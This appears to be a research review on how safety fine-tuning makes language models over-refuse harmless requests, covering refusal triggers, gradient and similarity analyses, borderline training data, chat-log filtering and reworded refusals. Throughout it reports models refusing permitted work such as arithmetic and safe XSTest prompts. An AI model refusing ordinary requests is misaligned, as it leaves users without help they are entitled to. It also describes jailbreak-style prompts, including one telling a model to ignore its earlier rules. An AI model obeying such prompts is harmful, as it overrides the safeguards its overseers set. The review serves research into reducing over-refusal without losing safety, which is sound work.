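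The researchers also replaced the matched examples with their second and third rewordings, which are less like the harmful requests. Refusals on Koala rose from 21.11% to 54.56% with the second rewordings and to 60.34% with the third, which is slightly worse than with 22,000 Alpaca examples. This is good evidence that similarity causes the benefit, because the rewordings come from the same harmful requests and differ mainly in how closely they match them.

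The researchers suggest that words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute", which sound dangerous but are routine in database work, could act as refusal triggers in SQL tasks. The maths result is harder to explain this way, because a problem about sharing apples contains no such words. The model may instead have learned to judge requests by their style. If all the harmful requests in the training data are written in one style and all the harmless ones look like Alpaca, the model can fit the data by answering whatever looks like Alpaca and refusing everything else. Matched examples would prevent this, because harmful and harmless requests would then look alike and differ only in harm. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it would account for why a few requests about offices and videos made the model willing to do arithmetic again.

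Another of the paper's experiments used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a rule rewards safe ones. The version with Alpaca refused none of the maths problems but still refused 98.48% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Adding the matched examples lowered that to 57.09%, but with a larger loss of safety, as harmful compliance on SorryBench rose from 8.22% to 25.33%. Models therefore refused borderline prompts under both training methods, but whether they refused maths problems depended on the method.

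These results are relevant to chat-log filtering, although none of the experiments used a chat log. If a developer's toxicity filter deletes borderline prompts along with harmful ones, and the developer then adds refusals, the harmless training examples may look more like Alpaca than like the matched examples.

### How refusal spreads to similar prompts

Refusal triggers explain over-refusal through the content of the training requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* starts from the training updates themselves. Each update changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt, so training on one prompt also changes the answers to others. For a small step, the change for another prompt x′ after training on prompt x with answer y is approximately

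change in log-probabilities for x′ ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

G measures how far the model's current prediction is from the training answer, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. K, the important term here, measures how similarly the model's outputs for the two prompts respond to changes in its parameters. If K is large, teaching the model to refuse x also makes it more likely to refuse x′, whereas if K is zero, training on x doesn't affect its response to x′.

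If K is high between the harmless question "How to kill a python process" and "How to kill a person", every update that teaches the model to refuse the second question also pushes it towards refusing the first. Only training on helpful answers to similar enough harmless prompts pushes the other way. The researchers apply the formula to the first token of the answer because that token largely determines whether the model refuses.

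Researchers tracked three prompts while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B to see how refusal spreads. One asked about getting rid of people the user dislikes, another about eliminating jobs at a company, and the third about how hurricanes form. At each stage, they added up the probabilities the model gave to a fixed list of refusals, such as "I'm sorry". The total reached about 10% even for the ordinary hurricane question during the early and middle stages of training.

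Even with a 10% chance of refusing, the model still gave helpful answers to ordinary questions, because those answers remained more likely and the researchers always chose the most likely next token. But many chatbots choose tokens partly at random, so the same probability could make them occasionally refuse ordinary requests. In a later test with 300 general prompts from Alpaca, the refusal probability also rose sharply during standard safety training.

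The researchers then estimated K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless borderline prompts and 25 ordinary ones. K between the harmful and borderline prompts stayed high throughout training. They conclude that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't teach the model to separate these two groups, so refusals of harmful prompts inevitably spread to borderline ones.

The high similarity between the harmful and borderline prompts may partly reflect shared wording and length that real users' harmful and borderline requests would not have. Both groups came from XSTest, where the two kinds are near-copies of each other, while the ordinary prompts came from Alpaca.

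Better evidence comes from changing K and measuring refusals. Before the usual safety training, the researchers trained the models to give harmful and borderline prompts different internal representations, which greatly reduced K between the two groups. Refusals of hard OR-Bench prompts fell from 66% to 29% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 41% to 15% for Llama 3, while the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell by only one or two percentage points. Adding the same borderline prompts to the fine-tuning data, with helpful answers, had a much smaller effect.

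The specially trained models did worse on some other measures. When GPT-4o-mini compared answers to general requests, it chose those of the specially trained Qwen2.5-7B 45.8% of the time and those of the version with standard safety training the rest of the time. Llama 3's knowledge scores also fell, by up to six points on one test. The extra training stage may have changed more than the similarity between harmful and borderline prompts, so the experiment supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

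### What happens inside the network

A model can represent harmful and harmless prompts differently in one part of its network and still give the wrong answer. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined how chat models represent these prompts from layer to layer. At layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat's 32 layers, harmful and borderline prompts formed visibly different groups, but the groups increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. The model seems to have the information it needs to tell the prompts apart, but to lose some of it or stop using it before writing an answer.

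This evidence comes from plots that reduce thousands of dimensions to two. Groups that overlap on such a plot may still be separate in the dimensions it leaves out.

Chen and colleagues also examined gradients, which give the direction in which each training example pushes the model's parameters. Gradients from harmful examples were very similar, so they reinforced one another. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the top 10 directions contained 78% of their total squared length. Gradients from harmless prompts with helpful answers were much more scattered, with only 29% in the top 10 directions.

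For a harmless prompt, Chen and colleagues define a refusal margin as

m = log(probability of a refusal) − log(probability of a helpful answer)

A positive margin means that the model favours the refusal. Let h be the average gradient from the harmful examples. Let r be the gradient that would come from pairing the harmless prompt with a refusal, and u the gradient from pairing it with a helpful answer. After a small training step of size η on the harmful examples alone,

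change in m ≈ η · (r · h − u · h)

The dot products measure how closely two directions align. If the update from the harmful examples aligns more with refusing the harmless prompt than with answering it, the margin rises. Suppose a step raises the log-probability of the refusal by 0.3 and of the helpful answer by 0.1. Both responses become more likely, but the ratio of the refusal's probability to the helpful answer's rises by about 22%.

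Chen and colleagues checked how often this happens by testing 200 harmless borderline prompts on each of three models after every round of training. A sufficient condition for the margin to rise held for 70% to 84% of the prompts. However, the changes predicted by the formula correlated only weakly to moderately with the measured changes, at 0.24 to 0.37. Harmful examples tend to pull borderline prompts towards refusal, but the formula is a poor guide to which prompts will move most. Chen and colleagues say they haven't shown that this pull is the only cause of over-refusal.

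The gradients may line up more because the refusals used in training are worded alike than because the requests are harmful. Chen and colleagues tested this by attaching the same refusals to harmless prompts. The top 10 directions contained 29% of the gradients' strength with helpful answers, 57% with refusals to harmless prompts, and 78% with refusals to harmful requests. By this measure, the refusals alone account for 28 of the 49 points between the lowest and highest figures, but only 8 of 35 after subtracting the average gradient within each group. Repetitive answers are therefore part of the problem. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also found that formulaic openings can make a model more sensitive to superficial cues.

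When Chen and colleagues halved the weight of harmful examples, the model became slightly more compliant, but the loss of safety was larger. Compliance with hard OR-Bench prompts rose from 66.0% to 68.6%, while the share of safe responses on JailbreakBench fell from 96% to 86%. They got better results when they left the harmful examples unchanged and altered how the model learned from borderline ones. They removed the part of each borderline example's gradient that lay in the 10 refusal directions, and trained the model to keep its representations of harmful and borderline prompts apart. Compliance with hard OR-Bench prompts rose to 77.0%, with no loss on JailbreakBench. The method is useful, but this result tests the explanation only indirectly, because the harmful gradients that supposedly cause the problem were still present.

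The explanations based on triggers, similarity and gradients largely agree. In all of them, learning to refuse a harmful request also changes how the model responds to harmless requests that it processes in a similar way. They differ more on where the model confuses the two kinds of request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* attributes the confusion to a similarity acquired in pretraining that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't remove. Chen and colleagues find that the model can still separate the prompts partway through its layers. Both claims can be true, because K measures how parameter changes across many layers affect the model's responses to prompts, while the plots show one layer at a time.

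An earlier study by Maskey and colleagues fits less well. They found that a single direction in a model's internal representations largely controls its refusals of harmful requests. Steering the model away from that direction reduced those refusals from 68% to 20%. But in those representations, the harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused lay among the prompts it answered, not near the harmful ones. If that holds generally, some over-refusal can't come from simply mistaking harmless requests for harmful ones. The studies used different prompts and layers, so it is too early to say which result is more typical.

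### How well would these results hold for current chatbots?

The models in these experiments have between 1 and 13 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's 8B model needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70B model to reach similar safety, and that it was harder to keep both compliance with harmful requests and false refusals low in smaller models. Experiments on small models may therefore overstate how much over-refusal the same data would cause in a large one.

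The training mixtures are also harsher than those companies normally use. The main comparison in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* combines refusals with generic Alpaca data and includes no borderline prompts. Meta's developers, by contrast, included borderline prompts with helpful answers to reduce false refusals. No company would release a model that refuses 96% of school maths problems, but such a model shows what can go wrong in an extreme case.

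The weighting probably makes that experiment harsher still. With α = 0.2, refusals would carry 20% of the total weight if the researchers averaged the losses on harmful and harmless examples separately, which seems likely. By comparison, refusals made up less than 5% of the data in Bianchi and colleagues' mixture with 1,000 safety examples. Taken literally, the formula instead adds up the losses over all the examples. With about 250 harmful examples and 22,000 harmless ones, the harmful examples would carry about 0.3% of the weight, assuming that individual losses are similar in size. That is probably too little to make a model refuse arithmetic.

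Another weak point is that *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* both count refusals by keyword search. The first also treats any response to a harmful request as harmful compliance if the response contains no refusal phrase, even if it is useless. This could exaggerate how much the matched examples reduce safety.

Measured refusal rates may depend heavily on the method used. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 4.93% of hard OR-Bench prompts before any further training, while Chen and colleagues, who used GPT-5.1 as a judge, report about 74%. The two sets of prompts are nearly identical, so the difference must come mostly from how the researchers ran the model or counted its refusals, and it is safer to compare results within each study than between them. Chen and colleagues' figures are probably more reliable, because they had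 people check a sample of 200 answers from a fine-tuned Llama 2. GPT-5.1 counted 19.5% of these as refusals, and the human raters counted 21.5%.

Chen and colleagues also tested their method on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. After ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture that included 100 borderline prompts with helpful answers, the model complied with 94.6% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, another over-refusal benchmark. Their method raised that to 96.9%, the largest gain for Qwen3-8B on the five over-refusal tests. On hard OR-Bench prompts it added 0.16 points, compared with 11 on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Newer models may start with less over-refusal to remove, or the method may work less well on them.

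## What happens to refusals when borderline prompts are left out or added?

If a developer filters out everything in WildChat that looks unsafe, and later adds a safety set that pairs harmful requests with refusals, the training data may contain no helpful answers to questions that look unsafe. The model could then learn to refuse all such questions.

No one has tested this whole sequence on WildChat, but several studies have tested the last step by training models on refusals with and without harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. These studies always paired the harmless prompts with helpful answers. A raw log also contains borderline prompts that the chatbot refused, and deleting those could reduce over-refusal, so the results apply best to logs in which the chatbot usually helped with borderline prompts.

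### Training on refusals alone

Lambert and colleagues removed harmful and borderline examples together when they took the safety data out of Tülu 3, so their result doesn't show the effect of each. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *WildTeaming at Scale*, using WildJailbreak, a safety dataset they had built.

They started with conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M that OpenAI Moderation had flagged, and kept about 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. GPT-4 found about 5,700 distinct jailbreak tactics in these prompts, such as putting a content warning before the request. A toxicity filter would have deleted all of these conversations, and those from WildChat should be missing from the current public release.

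Language models then wrote about 262,000 new prompts and answers of four types.

| Form of the prompt | Harmful, with refusals | Harmless, with helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Jailbreak-style | 82,728 | 78,706 |

One of the harmless direct prompts is a question about how to avoid bacteria when preparing raw sushi. A harmless jailbreak-style prompt includes instructions for the model to ignore its earlier rules and speak in coded language, but the question is only why left-handed people might face bias at work.

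Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general instructions plus 50,000 examples of each type, then repeated the training with some types left out. The table shows the results as percentages. The harmful direct requests used for testing came from HarmBench, and the jailbreak-style test prompts came from the same process as the training data.

| Safety data added | XSTest safe prompts refused | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused | Harmful direct requests answered | Harmful jailbreaks answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
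|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 0.8 | 59.1 | 71.0 | 75.9 |
| All four types | 8.8 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 74.6 |
| Harmful only, both forms | 10.0 | 54.4 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 73.9 |
| Direct only | 6.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 57.5 | 72.4 |
| Direct, harmful only | 10.4 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 58.2 | 74.5 |
| Jailbreak-style only | 6.8 | 2.8 | 20.8 | 2.5 | 72.6 |
| Jailbreak-style, harmful only | 7.2 | 54.8 | 32.1 | 1.0 | 73.5 |

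A model trained without any harmless examples refused 54.4% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts, compared with 1.6% for a model trained on all four types of example. The harmful jailbreaks in the training data must have taught the model to refuse prompts written like jailbreaks, because models trained only on direct requests refused at most 2% of the same harmless prompts.

The effect on direct questions was much smaller. With training on harmful data alone, the over-refusal rate on XSTest rose only from 8.8% to 10.0%, or three prompts out of 250, though Jiang and colleagues conclude that such training causes over-refusal there too. For models trained only on direct requests, the difference was ten prompts, which could be real or due to chance.

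This is surprising because Bianchi and colleagues found heavy over-refusal on XSTest when safety examples made up 9% of the training data. If every type kept its 50,000 examples, harmful direct requests made up about 14% of the data here. The 300,000 general instructions may have included enough sensitive but harmless questions to prevent the problem. The refusals were also detailed and meant to be helpful, which may have made the model less likely to refuse harmless questions too. A developer who deletes the borderline prompts from one chat log may therefore see little change in how the model treats direct questions, if the rest of the data is large and varied.

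Leaving out the harmless examples did far more damage when the training data was narrower. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text, to refuse harmful requests to locate something in a picture, such as a spot where someone could take drugs without staff noticing. Their training data had 120 refusals, 1,548 ordinary object-finding tasks, and 1,400 harmless requests similar to the harmful ones, paired with the model's own correct answers. They then removed all 1,400 harmless requests and trained again from the same starting model.

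| Measure (%) | With the 1,400 harmless requests | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused (VLSU) | 96.5 | 99.8 |
| Requests relying on stereotypes refused (BBQ-V) | 92.8 | 99.8 |
| Requests to misuse a robot refused (Asimov-2.0) | 68.9 | 100 |
| Harmless VLSU requests refused | 3.7 | 68.0 |
| Harmless BBQ-V requests refused | 1.3 | 100 |
| Harmless MOSSBench questions refused | 24.7 | 91.3 |
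| Success at ordinary object finding | 65.4 | 65.1 |

The model refused almost every harmful request, but that is of little value because it also refused most of the harmless ones. Refusals made up only 7% of the remaining data, but the other 93% was all object finding, with nothing like a sensitive question. The model remained about as good at ordinary object finding, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the problem. These results may not apply to text-only chatbots, whose training data is usually much more varied.

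Training a model to refuse requests on one subject can also make it refuse safe requests on others. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen3-8B, a text model, to refuse requests for political propaganda and targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions about politics. In one version, they trained it on about 40,400 harmful political requests paired with refusals, with no harmless examples. By the fourth pass through the data, the model refused 84.75% of harmful political requests, up from 9.47%. It also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%, though XSTest covers subjects far from propaganda, such as video games and computer processes.

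The same training also cut the model's average rate of unsafe answers on three tests of other kinds of harm, from 26.26% to 0.14%. A developer who tested only harmful requests would have thought this their best model, but López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the improvement from the rise in over-refusal.

### Lookalikes help most with prompts like them

López-Ávila and colleagues also made pairs of prompts on the same political subject, one asking for facts and the other for persuasion. For example, one prompt asks what part the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the other asks for an argument that the force acted maliciously. They added 4,986 of the factual prompts to the training data and tested the model on new pairs. Its refusal rate fell from 32.94% to 4.16% on factual prompts and from 91.88% to 87.72% on persuasion prompts.

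In a longer training run that already included general harmless prompts, adding 5,000 factual political prompts cut refusals of factual questions from 53.0% to 4.6%, but the refusal rate on XSTest stayed at 13.2%. The political lookalikes therefore reduced over-refusal only about politics. This fits the finding in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that a few hundred closely matched harmless examples worked better than 22,000 ordinary ones.

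The format of the prompts also matters. In another test, Shayegani and colleagues removed the safety examples that called for answers in words, both harmful and harmless, but kept those that called for marking a location. Over-refusal of location requests stayed below 5%, but over-refusal on MOSSBench, where the model answers in words, rose from 24.7% to 55.0%.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison between sets of borderline prompts in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. They built a set of only 2,400 examples, half harmful and half borderline. To make the borderline half, one model rewrote prompts from OR-Bench until a safety classifier labelled them unsafe or controversial, while another checked that they were still harmless. A safety filter would delete such prompts by mistake.

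They started with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had no earlier safety training and used the same method to train it on either their own set or all of WildJailbreak. The table shows how often each version refused harmless prompts in five tests.

| Test | Trained on WildJailbreak (%) | Trained on Li and colleagues' set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 6.4 | 34.8 |
| OKTest | 6.6 | 13.7 |
| PHTest | 33.0 | 27.7 |
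| EvoRefuse | 47.9 | 51.9 |
| FalseReject | 48.7 | 10.5 |

WildJailbreak has about 129,000 harmless examples and the other set has 1,200, yet the model trained on WildJailbreak refused nearly half of the harmless prompts in two of the tests. Each model did best on the test that had inspired its training set. Jiang and colleagues based their harmless direct prompts on the categories in XSTest, and Li and colleagues modelled their rewriting process on the one behind FalseReject. So a low over-refusal rate may only show that the test resembles the training data.

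That is an argument for keeping the borderline prompts in a chat log, because they come from the kind of people who will use the finished model. It is still an inference, because language models wrote or rewrote the borderline prompts in all of these studies, and nobody has compared those prompts with an equal number of real ones.

### Losing useful prompts by accident

A developer can also lose these prompts without setting out to filter them, simply by checking the answers. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, took harmless jailbreak-style prompts from WildJailbreak and had Llama 3 8B answer each one four times. They kept a prompt if at least one answer was not a refusal, and used one of the helpful answers for training. If the model refuses a prompt with probability q each time, independently, then

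P(the prompt is kept) = 1 − q⁴

A prompt that the model refuses half the time has a 94% chance of staying in the training data. This check is much less likely to remove borderline prompts than RIP, which can drop a prompt because of a single refusal among 64 answers.

But Gupta and colleagues still lost the prompts that the model refused most consistently. About 9% of the prompts failed the check, and all four of the model's answers to each of those were refusals. The model refused 17.5% of the time overall, so these prompts account for about half of all the refusals in the sample. The training data therefore left out the prompts on which over-refusal was worst, though some of them may have been harmful. A stronger model or a person could have written answers to them instead.

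López-Ávila and colleagues found a similar gap among harmful prompts. They told Qwen3-8B to refuse 40,293 harmful political prompts and kept only the answers that WildGuard classified as refusals. After one attempt per prompt, 8,009 (19.88%) had no acceptable refusal, and the simplest version of their process silently dropped them. Retrying with up to four rounds of stronger instructions left only 79 prompts without an acceptable refusal.

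The results show how an ordinary quality check can remove a fifth of the prompts. The removal is not random, because a model fails to refuse mostly where it is most inclined to help. The results do not show that dropping those 8,009 prompts did any harm. Dropping them did not cause the jump to 74% over-refusal on XSTest, because that model was trained on the version with the repeated attempts.

### How many borderline examples are needed, and what do they cost?

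Developers have chosen very different proportions of requests to answer and requests to decline. WildJailbreak has about as many harmless examples as harmful ones. In the vision-language experiment, harmless requests outnumbered refusals by about 12 to 1. CoCoNot, a 2024 dataset in which safety is only one of several reasons for declining a request, has nearly the reverse ratio. Li and colleagues list about 11,000 examples, plus a contrast set of about 900 requests that a model should answer.

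Developers can also add borderline examples after the main safety training. In *POROver*, Karaman, Zabir and colleagues (2024) first trained Microsoft's Phi-3 7B on 20,000 general prompts and 20,000 toxic ones, with answers from GPT-4o. The model then refused 45.2% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. They found 2,013 other harmless OR-Bench prompts that it refused and made each into a DPO preference pair, with a helpful GPT-4o answer as the chosen response and the model's own refusal as the rejected one. They added 166 pairs based on toxic prompts, with the safer answer as the chosen one.

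The next table compares results with and without the borderline examples. Each row uses its own tests, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. The results from Gupta and colleagues are for the 8B model trained on a random selection of harmful jailbreaks, and those from Shayegani and colleagues are for requests that rely on stereotypes.

| Study | Borderline examples added | Harmless prompts refused (%), without and with | Harmful requests answered (%), without and with |
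|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 100,000 | 54.4 → 1.6 | 0.2 → 1.7 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 1,194 | 78.6 → 30.0 | 3.1 → 7.9 |
| Li and colleagues | 1,200 | 56.5 → 27.7 | 2.1 → 4.4 |
| Karaman and colleagues | 2,013 | 45.2 → 15.0 | 1.5 → 2.1 |
| Shayegani and colleagues | 1,400 | 100 → 1.3 | 0.2 → 7.2 |

About 1,200 to 2,000 borderline examples were enough to cut over-refusal by half or more. None of the studies varied only the number of borderline examples, so the smallest useful number is unknown. Jiang and colleagues varied the total amount of safety data, harmful and harmless combined. Even 2,000 examples helped considerably, but it took up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general instructions, for the model to handle more than 95% of both harmful and harmless test prompts correctly.

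Adding about a thousand harmless examples often still left a lot of over-refusal. In Gupta and colleagues' study, the 8B model refused 22.4% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts before any of this training and somewhat more afterward. A 3B model refused 14.3% before training, 91.4% after training on harmful jailbreaks alone, and still 52.4% when the harmless examples were mixed in. Meta's Llama 3 developers had a similar experience with smaller models.

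The choice of harmful examples also affected how often the model refused. When Gupta and colleagues trained the 8B model on the jailbreaks that most often worked on it, along with the same harmless prompts, it answered 5.1% of harmful jailbreaks instead of 7.9%, but refused 49.0% of the harmless lookalikes instead of 30.0%.

Li and colleagues kept every training set at 2,400 examples, so their model without borderline data had twice as many harmful examples, which accounts for some of the difference. When they trained on 2,400 borderline examples alone, over-refusal fell further, to 18.1%, but the model gave unsafe answers to 27.4% of harmful requests. Karaman and colleagues took their training prompts from the same collection as their main test. On XSTest, over-refusal fell only from 7.2% to 6.0%, a difference of three prompts. General ability hardly changed, with the win rate on AlpacaEval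 2 going from 27.52% to 26.91%.

In the table, harmful compliance rose by between 0.6 and 7 percentage points, and over-refusal fell by at least ten times as much. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what people ask and how bad the harmful answers are. At the rates from Gupta and colleagues, adding the harmless examples prevents about 49 refusals per 100 harmless lookalikes and leads to about 5 more harmful answers per 100 jailbreaks. If users sent ten jailbreaks for every harmless lookalike, the model would give about one extra harmful answer for each harmless request it stopped refusing.

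Adding the harmless requests reduced refusals much more for harms that the safety data did not cover. Shayegani and colleagues trained their model without any examples of robot misuse. It refused every harmful request for a robot to locate something when trained without the harmless requests, but only 68.9% when trained with them.

López-Ávila and colleagues found an even sharper contrast after 12 passes through the data. A model trained only on political refusals refused 70% of the safe XSTest prompts and gave unsafe answers 0.2% of the time on the three general harm tests. A second model, whose training data also included 4,954 general harmless prompts, refused only 3% of the safe XSTest prompts but gave unsafe answers 20.6% of the time, not far below the untrained model's 26.26%. It still refused 76% of harmful political requests, compared with 84% for the first model. The researchers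 also generated the refusals differently for the two models, so the harmless prompts may not explain the whole gap.

The most likely explanation is that harmless examples stop refusals from spreading to both harmless requests and harmful requests on other subjects. A developer who adds them to a narrow safety set also needs harmful examples that cover other harms directly.

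## If the prompts are kept, how should the training answers respond to them?

A developer who keeps the risky and borderline prompts in a chat log still has to choose which replies to train on. The logged replies are one option, but they include the chatbot's refusals, which the model learns to imitate during supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on WildChat's recorded replies therefore learns part of OpenAI's refusal policy from 2023 and 2024, including its mistakes, even if the model's developer would refuse different prompts.

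### Refusals that have nothing to do with safety

Chatbots often refuse requests because they can't fulfil them, not because they object to them. To study both kinds of refusal, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues gathered 8,650 examples from public training datasets and labelled the reason for each refusal (*Cannot or Should Not?*, 2024). Of their 16 labels, 14 are reasons for refusing.

| The model should not do it | The model cannot do it |
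|---|---|
| The developer's instructions forbid it | It needs another medium, such as a drawing |
| It would be illegal | It is beyond the model's skill |
| The information is hazardous | It concerns events after the training data ends |
| It would infringe copyright | Nobody knows the answer |
| It would invade someone's privacy | The training data lacked the information |
| The content is sexual or offensive | The user left out something necessary |
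| | It asks for the model's personal preferences |
| | The question has a false premise |

The other two labels are for answers that don't refuse. One covers requests to transform text that the user supplies, such as translating a question about buying cannabis into German.

More than half of the examples (4,894) came from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Another 884 came from ShareGPT, a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations, 120 from Alpaca and 27 from Dolly. WildChat was not among the sources. These counts don't show how common refusals are in each dataset, because von Recum and colleagues found the examples by searching for text similar to refusals they already had. None of the refusals they found concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so developers can't rely on these datasets to teach a model to refuse such requests.

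Refusals for lack of ability go out of date as models improve. In one of the paper's illustrations, a chatbot declines to multiply 987,654 by 123,456 because it can't do so accurately. In another, it says it has no information after 2023. A newer model that copied these answers would deny abilities it has and give the wrong date for its own training data. A refusal to help with shoplifting doesn't go out of date. A developer might therefore sensibly keep that refusal and delete the other two.

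Refusals are hard to sort into categories. Four people independently labelled 501 of them, and all four chose the same category only 27% of the time. The sample was deliberately varied, which made it more difficult than a typical log, but much of the disagreement came from refusals that give no reason. "Sorry, I can't help with that" could fit almost any category in the table. GPT-4o matched the most common human label 51% of the time. A small classifier that von Recum and colleagues trained did about as well, at roughly half a cent per thousand refusals compared with $10 for GPT-4o. A developer can afford to run such a classifier over a million conversations, but should expect many errors on the harder cases.

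### Deleting the refusals

Some developers delete every refusal they can find instead of sorting them. Before its experiments, *WildTeaming at Scale* ran a keyword filter over its general instruction data, a mixture called Tulu 2. The filter removed answers containing phrases such as "I apologize, but" and "As an AI language model, I don't have personal", and left about 300,000 examples. The second phrase typically introduces a refusal to give an opinion, so the filter removed some refusals for lack of ability as well as refusals on principle. The researchers wanted to keep the model from learning self-contradictory refusals, presumably because the mixture combined several sources that refused different things.

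Hugging Face's model card for Zephyr (*zephyr-7b-beta*), a 7-billion-parameter chat model released in 2023, reports that removing the "in-built alignment" of the training datasets made the model more helpful and improved its score on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades answers out of 10. Much of that data came from ChatGPT, so this alignment was presumably ChatGPT's refusals and cautious phrasing. The card also warns that the model is likely to produce problematic text when someone prompts it to.

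Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.88 for its predecessor and 6.86 for Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which has ten times as many parameters. The card doesn't include a score for the same model trained with the alignment left in, so it doesn't show how much the deletion contributed to the 7.34.

Despite the warning, there are good reasons to delete the refusals. The refusals in a log reflect another company's policy, applied by an older model that often misjudged harmless requests. Copying them makes the new model less useful, and any safety it gains follows a policy its developer didn't choose. Some makers of open datasets also want models that refuse less than proprietary ones, which von Recum and colleagues describe as a way to set their models apart. A developer who deletes the refusals can still add a safety dataset afterwards.

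Deleting all the refusals leaves behind the harmful requests that the chatbot helped with. Suppose a log contains 1,000 harmful requests, of which the chatbot refused 800, and 500 borderline but harmless ones, of which it refused 50. Deleting the refusals removes 50 bad examples and 800 good ones. The 200 harmful requests that the chatbot helped with become the only examples of how to answer a harmful request, so the share of such examples that show a refusal falls from 80% to zero. The better the original chatbot was at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, the more good examples are lost for each bad one removed.

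The Tulu 2 experiments fit this reasoning but don't test it directly. Without added safety data, the model trained on the filtered mixture answered most direct harmful requests. But the researchers didn't train a model on the unfiltered mixture for comparison, and the refusals they removed may have offered little protection. The model also still refused some of XSTest's safe prompts, perhaps because the keyword filter missed some refusals or because the base model's web training data contained many of them.

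Deleting refusals also doesn't guarantee that the model will do what people ask. In an example from *Zephyr* (2023), a user writes "I want you to roast me." After supervised fine-tuning, the model insults the user's cooking and taste in music. After DPO, it cheerfully agrees but then offers constructive criticism about the user's lack of creativity. This is only one example, but it shows that preference training can lead a model to answer a politer request than the one the user made, without refusing.

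A developer who is unsure how often the model should refuse can postpone the decision. One technique puts a special marker at the start of every refusal in the training data, with different markers for different reasons. The developer can then set how probable a marker must be before the model refuses, which changes the refusal rate without retraining. This keeps the correct refusals that deletion would lose, but marking refusals by reason requires the same difficult sorting.

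### Giving the reason without the refusal

Another option is to rewrite the refusals, since small changes in wording can have a large effect. A typical refusal has a stock opening ("I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that") followed by an explanation. *Refuse without Refusal* tests what each part teaches a model. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to prepare three versions of the answer to each of 256 harmful requests from the safety data of Bianchi and colleagues, with the opening alone, the explanation alone, or both. They mixed each version with 1,024 ordinary Alpaca examples and trained four base models, which had no earlier chat training, on these mixtures.

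If a user asks how to blow up a house, a model trained only on the reasons for refusing replies that this is illegal and could kill people. This is still a refusal because the model gives no instructions. The same model will explain how to blow up a balloon, whereas a model trained on both the statement of refusal and the reasons apologizes and declines both requests.

The researchers repeated the experiment with up to 2,048 safety examples. The table shows how many of XSTest's safe prompts each model refused, and how many of the 100 harmful requests in a test called MaliciousInstruct it answered.

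| Model | Safety examples | Safe refused: opening only (%) | Safe refused: both (%) | Safe refused: reason only (%) | Harmful answered: both (%) | Harmful answered: reason only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | 52 | 61 | 29 | 2 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,048 | 84 | 65 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 256 | 44 | 51 | 25 | 0 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 2,048 | 59 | 57 | 32 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 256 | 50 | 56 | 32 | 3 | 3 |
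| Gemma 2 9B | 2,048 | 60 | 58 | 40 | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 256 | 69 | 63 | 35 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2,048 | 80 | 66 | 46 | 2 | 3 |

Dropping the opening reduced over-refusal by at least 18 percentage points in every row, and by 32 points for Llama with 256 examples. It also reduced over-refusal in larger models. With Llama 3.1 70B, the rate fell from 50% to 25%.

The effect on harmful requests was small but not always zero. With 512 examples, Mistral answered 12% of the MaliciousInstruct requests after training on reasons alone and 3% after training on both parts, and Gemma answered 11% and 6%. Across four jailbreak-style tests, the averages differed by only about one percentage point. Llama answered 20% of requests with reasons alone and 21% with both parts, and Mistral answered 15% and 16%.

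The over-refusal rates look high partly because the judge was told to count any answer with a disclaimer or ethical caution as a refusal, even if the answer went on to help. A good reply to the parent's question about cleaning products could count as a refusal because it warned never to mix them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from less moralizing rather than fewer refusals, though users would presumably welcome that too.

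Several follow-up experiments suggest that the repetition of the opening does much of the damage. The researchers varied the training answers for Llama 3.1 8B, always with the same 256 requests:

| Training answers | Safe XSTest prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 61 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 56 |
| One of 15 different refusals, then reason | 45 |
| Reason, then stock refusal | 40 |
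| Reason only | 29 |

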